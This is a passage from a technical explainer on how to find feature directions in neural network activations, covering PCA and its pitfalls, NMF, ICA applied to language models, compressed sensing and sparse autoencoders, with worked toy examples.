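Averaging made this possible because it removed most of the variation in topic and wording. On ordinary chat responses, the persona components explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance. The choice of characters also matters, because with a list of human professions alone, the greatest variation might have been along some other direction. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend finding the axis in other models more directly, by subtracting the average role vector from the average default vector. In the middle layer, the resulting direction had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with PC1, and the two worked equally well in interventions.

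The studies of weekdays and character counts applied PCA to vectors already narrowed down to one topic. Barez and colleagues report that in more general use, PCA usually does worse than simple methods based on labelled examples.

### Singular vectors of weight matrices

Researchers can also apply the SVD to a network's weights, which requires no activation data. It splits a weight matrix into a sum of simple parts:

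W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

For each part, the matrix projects its input onto v, multiplies the result by s, and writes it along u. This makes v a candidate reading direction and u a candidate writing direction. In 2022, Millidge and Black applied this decomposition to the attention modules and MLP blocks of GPT-2 and found that many singular vectors corresponded to groups of related tokens. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* develops the idea for MLP blocks as an alternative to training sparse autoencoders. *Beyond Components* uses singular directions to separate several computations within one attention module or MLP block.

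The singular vectors of a weight matrix have some of the same weaknesses as principal components. They must be perpendicular, and they are poorly determined when their singular values are nearly equal. The weights also show only which directions a module amplifies, but its actual inputs may contain little along those directions.

### A few very large activations

In many transformers, the first principal component of the residual stream mostly reflects a handful of unusual tokens whose activation vectors have enormous values in a few coordinates. These "massive activations" are usually strongest at the first token of a text, and they cause the attention modules to focus on that token, whatever it is.

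A single such token can determine PC1. If one vector in 128 is 50 times as long as the others, it contributes 2,500/2,627, or 95%, of the total squared length. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proves more generally that when one token's vector is long enough, the largest singular value must dominate the rest.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the effect in the middle layers of ten language models. PC1 accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. Leaving out the first token reduced PC1's share from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but in Qwen 2.5 7B the share was still 99.7%, because massive activations also occur elsewhere in the text. The effect also depends on the layer. In Pythia 1.4B, PC1 accounted for 93–94% of the variance in two earlier layers and 11% in the last.

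PC1 is important to the model in these cases, but it carries little information about the text. According to *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), massive activations behave like constants across inputs, yet setting just the largest few to zero makes a model collapse. Anyone looking for features of the text therefore has to deal with these activations first, for instance by removing PC1, rescaling every vector or leaving out the extreme tokens.

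Massive activations also make "variance explained" a misleading score for other methods. The sparse autoencoders that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the variance. But only about 0.11% of the variance lay outside PC1, and the autoencoders failed to explain a third of that.

### Variance and importance to the model

Even without massive activations, a feature's variance can be a poor guide to how much the model uses it. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to answer two independent yes-or-no questions about each input. The answer to the easy question was a linear function of the input, and the answer to the hard one was a complicated nonlinear function. The network learned both perfectly, and its output layer computed both answers linearly from the same activation vector. Yet the easy feature accounted for over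 50% of the variance in that vector and the hard one for about 5%. The top principal components separated inputs by the easy feature and showed almost nothing of the hard one.

The order of learning explains part of the gap. Networks tend to learn simple features first, and features learned first account for more of the variance. When the researchers trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed. The earlier report of these experiments, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), warns that autoencoders trained to minimise squared error may neglect the same features that PCA does.

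Large language models can also represent a property along a direction with little variance. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) used labelled examples to find directions that separate true from false statements. On three tasks, the truth direction accounted for 0.5% to 1% of the variance, while the highest-variance direction perpendicular to it accounted for 28% to 36%. On four other tasks, the truth direction accounted for 3% to 29%, so PCA might have found something close to it on some tasks but not others.

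Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, tested how well GPT-2 works with only its top components. After the third block of the network, just 2 of the 768 dimensions held 90% of the variance. Salfati then projected the activation vectors in blocks 3 to 8 onto the top components and measured perplexity. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a value of 47 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 47 equally likely tokens.)

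| Components kept | Share of variance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| all 768 | 100% | 47 |

The last 0.1% of the variance is clearly essential. Salfati argues that a direction's importance is its variance multiplied by the model's sensitivity to changes along it, and that PCA ignores sensitivity. But Salfati also found that sensitivity was about the same in all directions, so by that formula importance would be as concentrated as variance, which contradicts the table. Massive activations are a more likely explanation. Delisle and Tan found that PC1 held 97% of the variance in the middle of GPT-2, so most of the differences between ordinary tokens must lie in the small remainder.

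In Mistral 7B, Salfati compared the top 128 principal components of a middle layer with the 128 directions that best predicted the output of the last block. The two sets overlapped by only 4%. Two random sets of 128 directions in 4,096 dimensions would overlap by about 3%, if overlap means the share of one space that lies within the other. The high-variance directions were therefore almost no help in finding the predictive ones.

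*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found angles of 73 to 82 degrees at the final layer between the direction for the predicted token and the main axes of variance. Its explanation is that large variation along the directions that determine the choice between likely tokens would disturb the prediction. The angles alone are weak support for this, since even unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular.

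Variance is still relevant, however. *From Stories to Features* (2026) measured how much the MLP blocks of Qwen3-8B amplify or shrink a small change along each of about 1,000 directions. The blocks tended to preserve changes better along directions with more variance. Block 22 shrank changes along principal components only slightly, and changes along random directions about four times as much. Together with the AlexNet results, this suggests that high-variance directions are often worth examining, but it does not justify ignoring the others.

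### Waves that are not in the data

PCA can also produce patterns that look meaningful but come from the smoothness of the data. *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023) demonstrates that when signals change smoothly over time or space, or are shifted copies of one another, their principal components oscillate even if none of the signals does. Dyer and Kording (2023) discuss this result in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*.

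*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives a simple example. Suppose many neurons carry the same bump-shaped signal z(t), but neuron i carries it with strength aᵢ and a small time shift τᵢ. Its activity is then

aᵢz(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t)

where z′ is the slope of the bump, which is first positive and then negative. There is only one signal, but PCA needs a second component for the slope. Larger shifts add a third component, with another change of sign, and so on.

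More generally, if the covariance between the signals' values at two times depends only on how far apart those times are, the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix are approximately sine and cosine waves, whatever the signals look like. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, derives a similar result for physical systems that look the same at every position.

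Even random motion can produce such waves. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) analyses a point that moves by a random step at each moment. In a space with many dimensions, the point's position along component k after t of n steps follows cos(πkt/n). PC1 therefore traces half a wave and PC2 a whole one, and plotting one against the other gives a parabola. PC1 alone holds about 61% of the variance, so a high share of variance does not show that the pattern is meaningful either.

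Researchers risk misreading a smooth curve when they apply PCA to a network's weights over the course of training, or to activation vectors arranged by position in a text, because the curve may mean only that neighbouring points are similar. This is why the evidence from attention modules was so important for interpreting the curve of character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

All these problems arise partly because PCA uses only the covariance matrix, and very different datasets can have the same one. In the running example, a Gaussian cloud of points with no features could have the same principal components as the data containing A and B. The covariance matrix does not record that A and B are usually absent, or that their strengths are never negative.

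## Non-negative factorisation and independent component analysis

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) and independent component analysis (ICA) use some of the information that PCA ignores. NMF assumes that feature strengths are never negative. ICA assumes that features occur independently and that their strengths are non-Gaussian, and features that are usually absent do have non-Gaussian strengths. Each method's assumptions rule out many of the bases that would otherwise fit the data equally well, and under the right conditions only one basis remains.

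### Parts that can only add

Suppose the rows of a matrix X are activation vectors. NMF approximates X as a product

X ≈ FP

where each row of P is a candidate writing direction, called a part, and each row of F lists how strongly every part is present in one input. Several older methods use the same product with different constraints, as *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) points out. PCA requires the parts to be perpendicular, and k-means clustering requires each input to use exactly one part. NMF requires every entry of F and P to be zero or positive, and minimises the sum of the squared entries of X − FP.

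With this constraint, no part can cancel another. In the running example, PC1 had positive scores for French texts and negative scores for cooking texts, but NMF does not allow negative scores. Each part must be either absent or present to some degree, which often makes it easier to describe. Lee and Seung, who popularised the method in 1999, applied it to images of faces and obtained parts such as eyes and noses.

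The usual algorithm starts from random positive numbers and alternates between two updates:

F ← F × (XPᵀ) / (FPPᵀ)

P ← P × (FᵀX) / (FᵀFP)

Here × and / act on each entry separately. XPᵀ holds the dot product of each activation vector with each part, and FPPᵀ holds the same for the current reconstruction. If the reconstruction contains too little of a part, their ratio is above 1 and the part's strength rises. These updates are gradient descent with a step size chosen for each entry so that the usual subtraction becomes multiplication by a positive ratio, which means no entry can become negative. The error never increases, but the algorithm may settle on a solution that is not the best.

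For example, suppose two neurons with a ReLU represent French text along (0.8, 0.6) and cooking along (0.28, 0.96), and the algorithm has already found these parts. For a French input that isn't about cooking, both parts start with a strength of 0.5. The first update gives 0.56 for French and 0.44 for cooking, the second gives 0.61 and 0.40, and further updates slowly approach the correct values of 1 and 0.

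### When the factorisation is unique

*An NMF-Based Building Block for Interpretable Neural Networks With Continual Learning* (2023) notes that the factorisation is not unique in general. In the two-neuron example, the parts (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are the neuron axes, also reproduce every activation vector exactly with non-negative strengths. This is because the activation vectors lie in the wedge between the two writing directions, and any wider wedge around it without negative values also contains them.

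Barez and colleagues cite a proof by Donoho and Stodden that the solution is unique under separability, and describe this condition as every feature having at least one sufficiently pure example. The two-neuron example has pure inputs for both features but more than one solution, so pure inputs alone are not enough. They are enough if each part also has a neuron that no other part uses. The matrix that converts one solution into another then has no negative entries, and neither does its inverse, so it can only reorder and rescale the parts.

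This condition is sufficient but not necessary. It is also strong, because if each feature has a neuron that no other feature uses, that neuron is already a clean detector for the feature.

### Factorising image models

The activations of many image networks come straight from a ReLU, so they are never negative and NMF applies directly. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), Olah and colleagues factorised the activation vectors at every position of a single image into a few groups of neurons that tend to be active together. For each group, they showed where in the image it was active and generated a picture of what it responds to. This replaced hundreds of neurons with few enough groups for a person to take in at once, but groups found in one image may not recur in others.

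CRAFT, a method that Fel and colleagues published in 2023, takes crops of images that the network assigns to the same class and factorises their activation vectors into parts. If a part seems to mix several things, CRAFT takes the crops that activate it most and repeats the factorisation in an earlier layer. It also varies the strengths of the parts and measures how much of the change in the classifier's output comes from each, because a part can be easy to recognise and still have little effect on the classification.

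### Activations with negative values

Residual streams and gated neurons take both positive and negative values. Semi-non-negative matrix factorisation (semi-NMF) handles them by requiring only the strengths F to be non-negative, so the parts can have entries of either sign.

This makes the answer less certain. In the original running example, semi-NMF can return the two writing directions, but it can also replace A's direction (0.8, 0.6) with (0.6, 0.8) and still fit every input exactly. A text that is only French then has a strength of 1.17 on the new part and 0.35 on the cooking part. A penalty that favours few active parts would rule this solution out, because with the true writing directions such a text needs only one part. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* adds such a penalty to semi-NMF, on the grounds that only a few concepts are likely to be present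 in any one sample.

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, applied semi-NMF to the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small. They made the parts sparse instead of the strengths, by keeping the largest 1% of each part's entries (5% in GPT-2) at each step and setting the rest to zero. Each part was therefore a small group of neurons. They extracted 100 to 400 parts per layer from 200 sentences that GPT-4o-mini had written about 20 concepts.

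Shafran and colleagues first tested whether parts respond to what they seem to represent. GPT-4o-mini described each part from the text that activated it most, then wrote five sentences that fit the description and five that did not. More than three quarters of the parts responded more strongly to the matching sentences. The parts did about as well as publicly available sparse autoencoders, and better than sparse autoencoders of the same size trained on the same sentences. The same-size comparison is weak evidence, because sparse autoencoders need far more than 200 sentences, and they had trouble training them on so little data.

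They then amplified each part while the model continued the words "I think that", and GPT-4o-mini rated the text for fluency and how well it expressed the concept. Semi-NMF beat the sparse autoencoders in every layer tested. It often matched or beat a method that uses labelled examples, which takes the difference between the average activation vectors of sentences with and without the concept. But the absolute scores were low. Llama's average combined score for concept and fluency ranged from 0.10 to 0.45 out of 2, depending on the layer. In later layers, each part's description came from the tokens its output vector favours, so the test partly checked whether amplifying the part produced those same tokens.

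In GPT-2 Large, the parts for the seven days of the week shared a set of neurons, and each also had neurons of its own. Amplifying the shared neurons raised the scores of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying one day's own neurons raised that day's score by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered most of the others. The model seems to build "Tuesday" from a general weekday component and a correction specific to that day. Semi-NMF recovered this structure, which a single neuron does not reveal, without any labels for the days.

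Shafran and colleagues tested at most 500 parts, so it is unclear how well the method would work with the many thousands of features a large model might have.

### Independent component analysis, step by step

ICA began as a way to separate mixed signals, for instance to recover individual voices from several microphones that each record all of them. Hyvärinen (2013), in *Independent component analysis*, describes the usual procedure, which has three steps when applied to activation vectors:

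1. **Centring.** Subtract the average activation vector.
2. **Whitening.** Project onto the principal components and divide each projection by its standard deviation. The new coordinates are uncorrelated, and the data have a variance of 1 in every direction.
3. **Rotation.** Rotate the whitened data until the coordinates are as far from Gaussian as possible.

After whitening, independent component analysis only has to find a rotation. Whitening makes the coordinates uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1. If the true features are independent, they have the same properties once centred and scaled, and any linear map between two such sets of coordinates is a rotation, possibly with a reflection.

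In the running example, whitening gives the coordinates (A − B)/0.424 and (A + B − 0.2)/0.424. They are uncorrelated but not independent, because if A − B is 1, then A + B is also 1. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives (A − 0.1)/0.3 and (B − 0.1)/0.3, which are the two features, shifted and scaled.

| Features present | Share of inputs | After whitening | After rotating by 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 81% | (0, −0.47) | (−0.33, −0.33) |
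| A only | 9% | (2.36, 1.89) | (3.00, −0.33) |
| B only | 9% | (−2.36, 1.89) | (−0.33, 3.00) |
| A and B | 1% | (0, 4.24) | (3.00, 3.00) |
| *Excess kurtosis of each coordinate* | | 2.6 and 2.6 | 5.1 and 5.1 |

ICA can find this rotation without knowing the features because a mixture of independent variables is closer to a Gaussian than the variables themselves. If a coordinate gets a share s of its variance from A and the rest from B, its excess kurtosis is

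s² × (excess kurtosis of A) + (1 − s)² × (excess kurtosis of B)

Both features have an excess kurtosis of 5.1, so an equal mixture of them has half that. As the direction rotates away from the principal components, its excess kurtosis rises to 3.2 at 15 degrees and 4.5 at 30 degrees, and peaks at 45 degrees.

Undoing the whitening gives the reading directions (0.96, 0.28) and (0.6, −0.8) in the original space, and inverting the whole map gives the writing directions. Unlike PCA, ICA needs perpendicular axes only in the whitened space, where the feature directions are perpendicular.

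Kurtosis is easy to calculate but is not always a good measure of distance from a Gaussian. A feature that is either 0 or 1 has an excess kurtosis of zero if it is present on 21% of inputs, although its distribution is far from Gaussian. Kurtosis also depends on fourth powers, so a few extreme tokens can dominate it. Many implementations therefore use the average of log cosh(y) for each coordinate y instead, because log cosh(y) grows only linearly with the size of y when y is large. In the running example, both measures select the same rotation.

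Doumanoglou and colleagues developed a related method for image networks. They look for a rotation after which, at each position in an image, as few coordinates as possible exceed a threshold. In the running example, the perpendicular axes (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8) would work with a threshold of 0.5, since each coordinate exceeds it exactly when its feature is present. But the first axis is A's writing direction, so the coordinate along it would still give the wrong strength for A when B is present.

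### Gaussian sources and the identifiability theorem

If A and B were Gaussian, the whitened data would form a round cloud whose density depends only on the distance from the centre. Every rotation of the cloud has the same distribution, so no measure of any kind could tell the correct rotation from the others. *Nonlinear independent component analysis for principled disentanglement in unsupervised deep learning* uses this argument to prove that Gaussian sources are impossible to recover. (Sources are the hidden variables, which here are the feature strengths.)

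Comon proved in 1994 that Gaussian sources are the only obstacle of this kind. His theorem assumes that:

- the activation vector is a fixed linear mixture of the sources
- the sources are independent of one another, and none is constant
- at most one source is Gaussian
- there are as many sources as dimensions, and the mixture is invertible.

Any invertible linear map that makes the coordinates independent then recovers the sources, up to their order, sign and scale. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) applies this theorem to the search for concepts in a trained model's activation vectors. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024) shows that the result also holds when there are fewer sources than dimensions, as long as the sources' writing directions are linearly independent.

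*Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) traces the result to earlier theorems about the Gaussian distribution, including one by Darmois and Skitovich. They showed that if two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, every variable that appears in both sums must be Gaussian. So if no source is Gaussian, independent coordinates cannot share a source, and each coordinate contains exactly one.

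Forré also proves a version for data with added Gaussian noise. The sources remain identifiable if their writing directions are linearly independent and no source contains a Gaussian component, which could be mistaken for the noise. This version is more relevant to neural networks, where the combined effect of many weak features might resemble Gaussian noise.

These theorems assume that the exact distribution of the data is known. With a finite sample, an ICA algorithm returns components even when its input is pure noise, and it can get stuck on a poor solution. Hyvärinen therefore recommends running it from several starting points and on separate datasets, and trusting the components that reappear.

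### Making ICA work on language models

In 2023, sparse autoencoders beat ICA in early comparisons on language models. The comparisons used a standard ICA implementation that runs only on CPUs. One of the researchers wrote in the discussion of *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models* that ICA had received 10 to 50 times less data than the autoencoders.

Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, argue that the implementation was a large part of the problem. Activation vectors in language models are high-dimensional and include the massive activations that also distort PCA. Standard code also stops only when every component has stopped changing, so a handful of components that keep oscillating can make it reject a whole layer. Liu and Han made three changes:

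- They rescaled every activation vector to length 1 before centring, so that the longest vectors no longer dominated.
- If the strict stopping rule failed, they accepted a layer once 95% of its components were stable, and marked the rest as unstable.
- If a layer still failed, they halved the number of components and tried again.

They tested the first two changes on one million activation vectors from each of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers. The table shows how many layers produced an acceptable result.

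| Activation vectors | All components must be stable | 95% of components must be stable |
|---|---|---|
| original | 2 | 6 |
| rescaled to length 1 | 8 | 10 |

Liu and Han then ran ICA on each layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, again with one million activation vectors per layer. By comparison, each sparse autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Gemma 2, was trained on at least four billion tokens.

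In the running example, the activation vector has length 1.14 when both features are present, so rescaling reduces both strengths from 1 to 0.88. The strength of A then depends on whether B is present, which slightly violates the assumption of independence.

Projections onto random directions had an excess kurtosis close to zero. Projections onto the writing directions of sparse autoencoders had clearly higher values, and ICA components had the highest. ICA searches for such directions, so its values show only that the search worked. The values for the sparse autoencoders are more informative, because their training does not reward kurtosis. They suggest that projections onto directions that people find interpretable are often far from Gaussian.

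### Labelling the components

To check whether the components were interpretable, Liu and Han sampled 50 stable ones from each model. An annotator examined the texts that activated each component most strongly, proposed a label, and tested it on new sentences. For example, a GPT-2 Small component labelled "after" scored −22.4 at that word in a sentence about playing outside after homework. Replacing "after" with "when" changed the score to −1.0. (The sign of a component is arbitrary.) Another component responded strongly to advice about video games, but not to a sentence with the same structure about waiting for dinner guests.

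Of the 150 components, 142 received a label, 127 of them with high confidence. 54 components responded mainly to particular words and 33 to short phrases. Others depended on more context, such as one that responded to the second mention of one of two alternatives.

A second annotator then audited the 127 high-confidence labels by writing new sentences that should or should not activate each component. The annotator fully supported 121 labels, partly supported 6 and rejected none. On a scale from 0 to 10, 112 labels scored at least 8. The audit also made many labels more precise. For instance, "Scientific research, citation" became the full stop after the title in a scientific reference.

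These tests are stricter than looking only at the strongest activations, which made even random directions seem meaningful to Szegedy and colleagues. But the labels come from the method's developers, and the second annotator saw each original label before testing it. The sample also excluded unstable components. Most importantly, nobody labelled sparse autoencoder entries, principal components or random directions by the same procedure, so there is no baseline for the 142 out of 150.

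Liu and Han also found that components with higher kurtosis tend to need less context. They measured how many preceding tokens were needed to reproduce each component's activation, and the correlation between this number and kurtosis was between −0.41 and −0.50. A method that favours high kurtosis may therefore favour features of single words and short phrases, which are the easiest to label.

### Sparse probing and targeted probe perturbation

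Liu and Han compared ICA with other methods on two tests from SAEBench, a set of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders. Both tests use texts in known classes, such as news articles about world affairs, sport or business. The positive and negative values of an ICA component can mean different things, so Liu and Han counted them as two separate features.

Sparse probing tests whether a few features hold most of the information about a class. The method averages each feature's activation over the tokens of a text, then ranks the features by how much their averages differ between texts inside and outside the class. It then trains a linear probe on only the top k features and measures the probe's accuracy on new texts.

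Wrong directions can still score highly. In the running example, PC1 alone could identify French texts with 99% accuracy, because it fails only on the 1% of inputs that contain both features. The correct reading direction for A would reach 100%, only one percentage point higher.

Targeted probe perturbation detects this kind of mixture. It trains a linear probe for every class, then sets the N features most associated with one class to zero, rebuilds the activation vectors, and measures how much this affects each probe. The score is high if the probe for the chosen class gets much worse and the others barely change. In the running example, removing PC1 would make French texts and cooking texts identical, so both probes would get worse. Removing the ICA component for A would worsen only the French probe.

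ICA was competitive with public sparse autoencoders on sparse probing in all three models and consistently better than PCA. These results are averages over eight datasets and two layers per model. ICA also beat smaller sparse autoencoders in the one layer where Liu and Han could compare them, so the small size of its basis does not explain its good results.

On targeted probe perturbation, ICA beat the sparse autoencoders when N was small or moderate, but with larger N they caught up and sometimes overtook it. *Independent Component Analysis for LLM activations*, the project's website, explains that removing 500 features removes a much larger share of the ICA basis. GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions and therefore at most 1,536 signed ICA features, so 500 is about a third of them, compared with about 3% of a dictionary with 16,000 entries.

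Liu and Han graph both sets of results without listing the scores, so the size of these differences is hard to judge. They also warn that targeted probe perturbation is sensitive to its settings. The advantage over PCA on sparse probing is the more secure result and supports the idea that distance from a Gaussian is a better guide to features than variance.

ICA and sparse autoencoders found partly the same directions. For each component in the labelled sample, Liu and Han looked for the most similar sparse autoencoder direction in the same layer. The median cosine similarity was 0.42 to 0.44, depending on the model. In GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions, a random direction's best match among 30,000 others would have a similarity of only about 0.15, so the overlap is greater than chance, but most components have no close counterpart.

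### Dependent features

Features of text are often correlated. Recipes mention France more often than tax forms do, so a feature for France and a feature for cooking are unlikely to be independent. ICA cannot return two correlated features exactly, because whitening forces its coordinates to be uncorrelated.

The error may be modest. If A and B had a correlation of 0.5, two uncorrelated coordinates could each have a correlation of 0.97 with a different feature. ICA might not choose that pair, but Hyvärinen reports that it often estimates the sources well even when they are far from independent. The theorem doesn't guarantee the answer in such cases, so evidence that the components are correct has to come from testing them.

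### More features than dimensions

Standard ICA returns at most as many components as there are dimensions, which is a more serious limitation if the network uses superposition. With feature C added to the running example, the excess kurtosis is between 2.3 and 2.8 in every direction, so no direction stands out. Any two directions that ICA returns will be mixtures of features.

*Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* cites a theorem by Eriksson and Koivunen that covers any number of independent sources. If none of the sources is Gaussian and no two writing directions lie on the same line, the exact distribution of the activation vectors still determines all the writing directions. The directions of A, B and C meet the condition about lines. The opposite pairs that often emerged in the toy model of superposition do not, because the two features in a pair share a line.

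Whitening and rotation cannot find these extra directions, because they give only as many axes as the space has dimensions. Even when the right directions are known, recovering all three strengths requires a further assumption, such as that only a few features are active at once.

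## Sparse dictionaries with more directions than dimensions

If a network has more features than dimensions, a method that returns a basis has to represent some features as combinations of others. An overcomplete dictionary can have an entry for every feature, but many combinations of entries then add up to the same activation vector. Sparse methods choose among these combinations by assuming that only a few features are active at once.

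### Why sparsity makes recovery possible

In the running example, feature C has the writing direction (−0.96, 0.28). Suppose a dictionary contains only the writing directions of A and B, which form a basis of the plane. On an input with C alone, exactly one combination reproduces the activation vector:

(−0.96, 0.28) = −0.90 × (0.8, 0.6) − 0.85 × (0.28, −0.96)

Taken literally, these strengths mean that the text is French with strength −0.90 and about cooking with strength −0.85, but the network represented neither feature. If strengths cannot be negative, the two entries cannot describe C at all.

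Adding C to the dictionary allows a description that uses only C, at strength 1. It also allows infinitely many others, such as 0.45 for A, 0.43 for B and 1.5 for C. One way to choose among them is to minimize the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the strengths. The L1 norm is 1.76 (before rounding) for the description without C. It is 1 for the description that uses only C, the lowest of any exact description.

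The L1 rule does not always find the right description. When A and B are both present, the absolute strengths in the correct description sum to 2, but −1.11 for C and 0.05 for B give the same activation vector with a sum of 1.16. Requiring non-negative strengths rules this out, and the rule then exactly recovers any feature that is present alone and any pair. It still fails when all three features are present, because 0.10 for A and 0.15 for B give the same activation vector with a sum of 0.25 instead of 3.

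### Conditions from compressed sensing

Compressed sensing is the mathematical theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, give two conditions under which it guarantees perfect recovery:

- **Sparsity.** At most K of the N features are active at once, and K is much smaller than N.
- **Restricted isometry.** The map from feature strengths to activation vectors roughly preserves distances between sparse sets of strengths. If two sparse combinations gave the same activation vector, no method could tell them apart.

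Random writing directions meet the second condition with high probability if the number of dimensions is at least some constant times K ln(N/K). For N = 100,000 features with K = 50 active, K ln(N/K) is about 380, compared with 4,096 dimensions in the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B. The guarantee covers every combination of K features. With the simple ReLU readout in the toy model of superposition, that guarantee held only for roughly √m features in m dimensions.

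The directions of real features may overlap too much for this guarantee to apply. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found that the directions they learned from a small language model formed tight clusters of related features. Barez and colleagues think large overlaps between features are probably unavoidable in language models. When overlaps are large, several sparse combinations can produce the same vector. The guarantee also assumes that the writing directions are already known.

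### Learning the directions

Sparse coding, which Olshausen and Field developed in the 1990s, learns the directions and the strengths together. It looks for dictionary entries d₁ to d_N, each of length 1, and strengths for every activation vector h that minimise the average of

|h − (f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_N d_N)|² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |f_N|)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second is the L1 cost. A larger λ gives sparser descriptions and larger errors.

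Classical algorithms alternate between searching for the best strengths with the dictionary fixed and improving the dictionary with the strengths fixed. K-SVD, published by Aharon and colleagues in 2006, usually finds the strengths by orthogonal matching pursuit. This search picks the entry with the largest projection, subtracts its contribution, and repeats on what remains, refitting all the chosen strengths after each pick.

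When A and B are both present in the running example, the activation vector is (1.08, −0.36), and its projection onto each of their directions is 0.65. If the search picks A first and subtracts 0.65 times its direction, the remainder has a projection of 0.88 onto B. The search therefore picks B next, and refitting gives both features their correct strength of 1.

K-SVD then updates the dictionary one entry at a time. For each entry, it takes the inputs that use it, subtracts the contributions of all other entries, and replaces the entry with the first singular vector of the remainder, which is the single direction that best fits that remainder.

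Sparse coding had some success with word vectors before anyone applied it to large language models. Klindt and colleagues describe a 2015 test by Faruqui and colleagues, in which people saw several words that scored highly on one direction and tried to pick out an added word that didn't belong. They succeeded 57% of the time with the original axes and 71% of the time with the axes from sparse coding.

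### A sparse autoencoder, step by step

A sparse autoencoder replaces the search with a small neural network. Bricken and colleagues used this design:

1. Subtract a learned vector b_d from the activation vector h.
2. Multiply the result by the encoder matrix W_e and add a bias b_e. This gives one number per dictionary entry.
3. Apply ReLU. The results are the strengths f.
4. Multiply f by the decoder matrix W_d and add b_d back. This gives the reconstruction ĥ.
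5. Compute the loss |h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N), and adjust all the weights by gradient descent to reduce it.

The columns of W_d are the dictionary entries, so they are candidate writing directions, and the rows of W_e are candidate reading directions. Some early autoencoders used the same vectors for both, but Bricken and colleagues found that separate ones worked better. Entries for similar features had similar decoder columns, but their encoder rows tilted away from each other, which helped distinguish the features. In a replication on another one-layer model, Neel Nanda found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between an entry's encoder and decoder vectors.

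Each decoder column must have length 1, because otherwise training could lower the L1 penalty without making any entry inactive. For example, making a column ten times as long and its strength a tenth as large would leave the reconstruction the same but cut its penalty by 90%.

The penalty uses the L1 norm because gradient descent cannot directly minimize the number of active entries. That number stays constant under almost any small change in the weights, so its derivative is almost always zero.

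The data don't determine the right λ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) varied λ and found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, with no sharp bend that might have marked a natural number of active features.

### What a single pass loses

*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes a sparse autoencoder as amortised inference. The encoder is trained once and then quickly computes strengths for any input, but these may not be the best strengths. The difference is called the amortisation gap.

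The running example has such a gap. The table compares the smallest exact non-negative description with the output of an encoder whose rows are the three writing directions and whose biases are zero. Both use the correct dictionary.

| Features present | Search: strengths of A, B, C | One encoder pass: strengths of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| any one feature | exact | exact |
| A and B | 1, 1, 0 | 0.65, 0.65, 0 |
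| A and C | 1, 0, 1 | 0.40, 0, 0.40 |
| B and C | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0.46, 0.46 |
| all three | 0.10, 0.15, 0 | 0.05, 0.11, 0 |

Other encoder weights could reduce the errors but not remove them, because no reading direction in the plane is perpendicular to the writing directions of the other two features.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that an encoder made of one linear map and one nonlinearity cannot recover every sparse combination of features when there are more features than dimensions and two or more can be active at once. This holds even where compressed sensing guarantees that a search could recover them. Before the nonlinearity, the encoder's values are a linear function of the activation vector, so they can vary in only as many dimensions as that vector has. In tests on GPT-2, O'Neill and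 colleagues found that encoders with extra layers could give more interpretable features.

The theorem doesn't establish how large the gap is. Liu and colleagues trained an encoder on the true feature strengths, together with the compression it had to undo. It recovered the features almost perfectly whenever there were enough dimensions for compressed sensing. Directions that develop alongside a simple readout may therefore be suited to simple readouts, and a language model's own neurons are readouts of this kind.

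Autoencoders did worse when they had to learn from activation vectors alone. In simulations for *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), they performed much worse than sparse coding, even with ample dimensions. Replacing the trained encoder with a search on the same dictionary did not close the gap, but a search that learned its own dictionary did much better. A poor encoder during training can therefore produce poor directions that a better search cannot fix afterwards.

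Speed is the main argument for accepting these losses, because a search has to solve a new optimisation problem for every input. Bricken and colleagues tried several classical methods before choosing an autoencoder, partly because it could be trained on billions of activation vectors. They also worried that a search might be too powerful and find features that the model cannot access. An encoder with one linear map and a ReLU is about as powerful as the first half of an MLP block, so the model can probably access the features it finds.

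### The comparisons that made autoencoders standard

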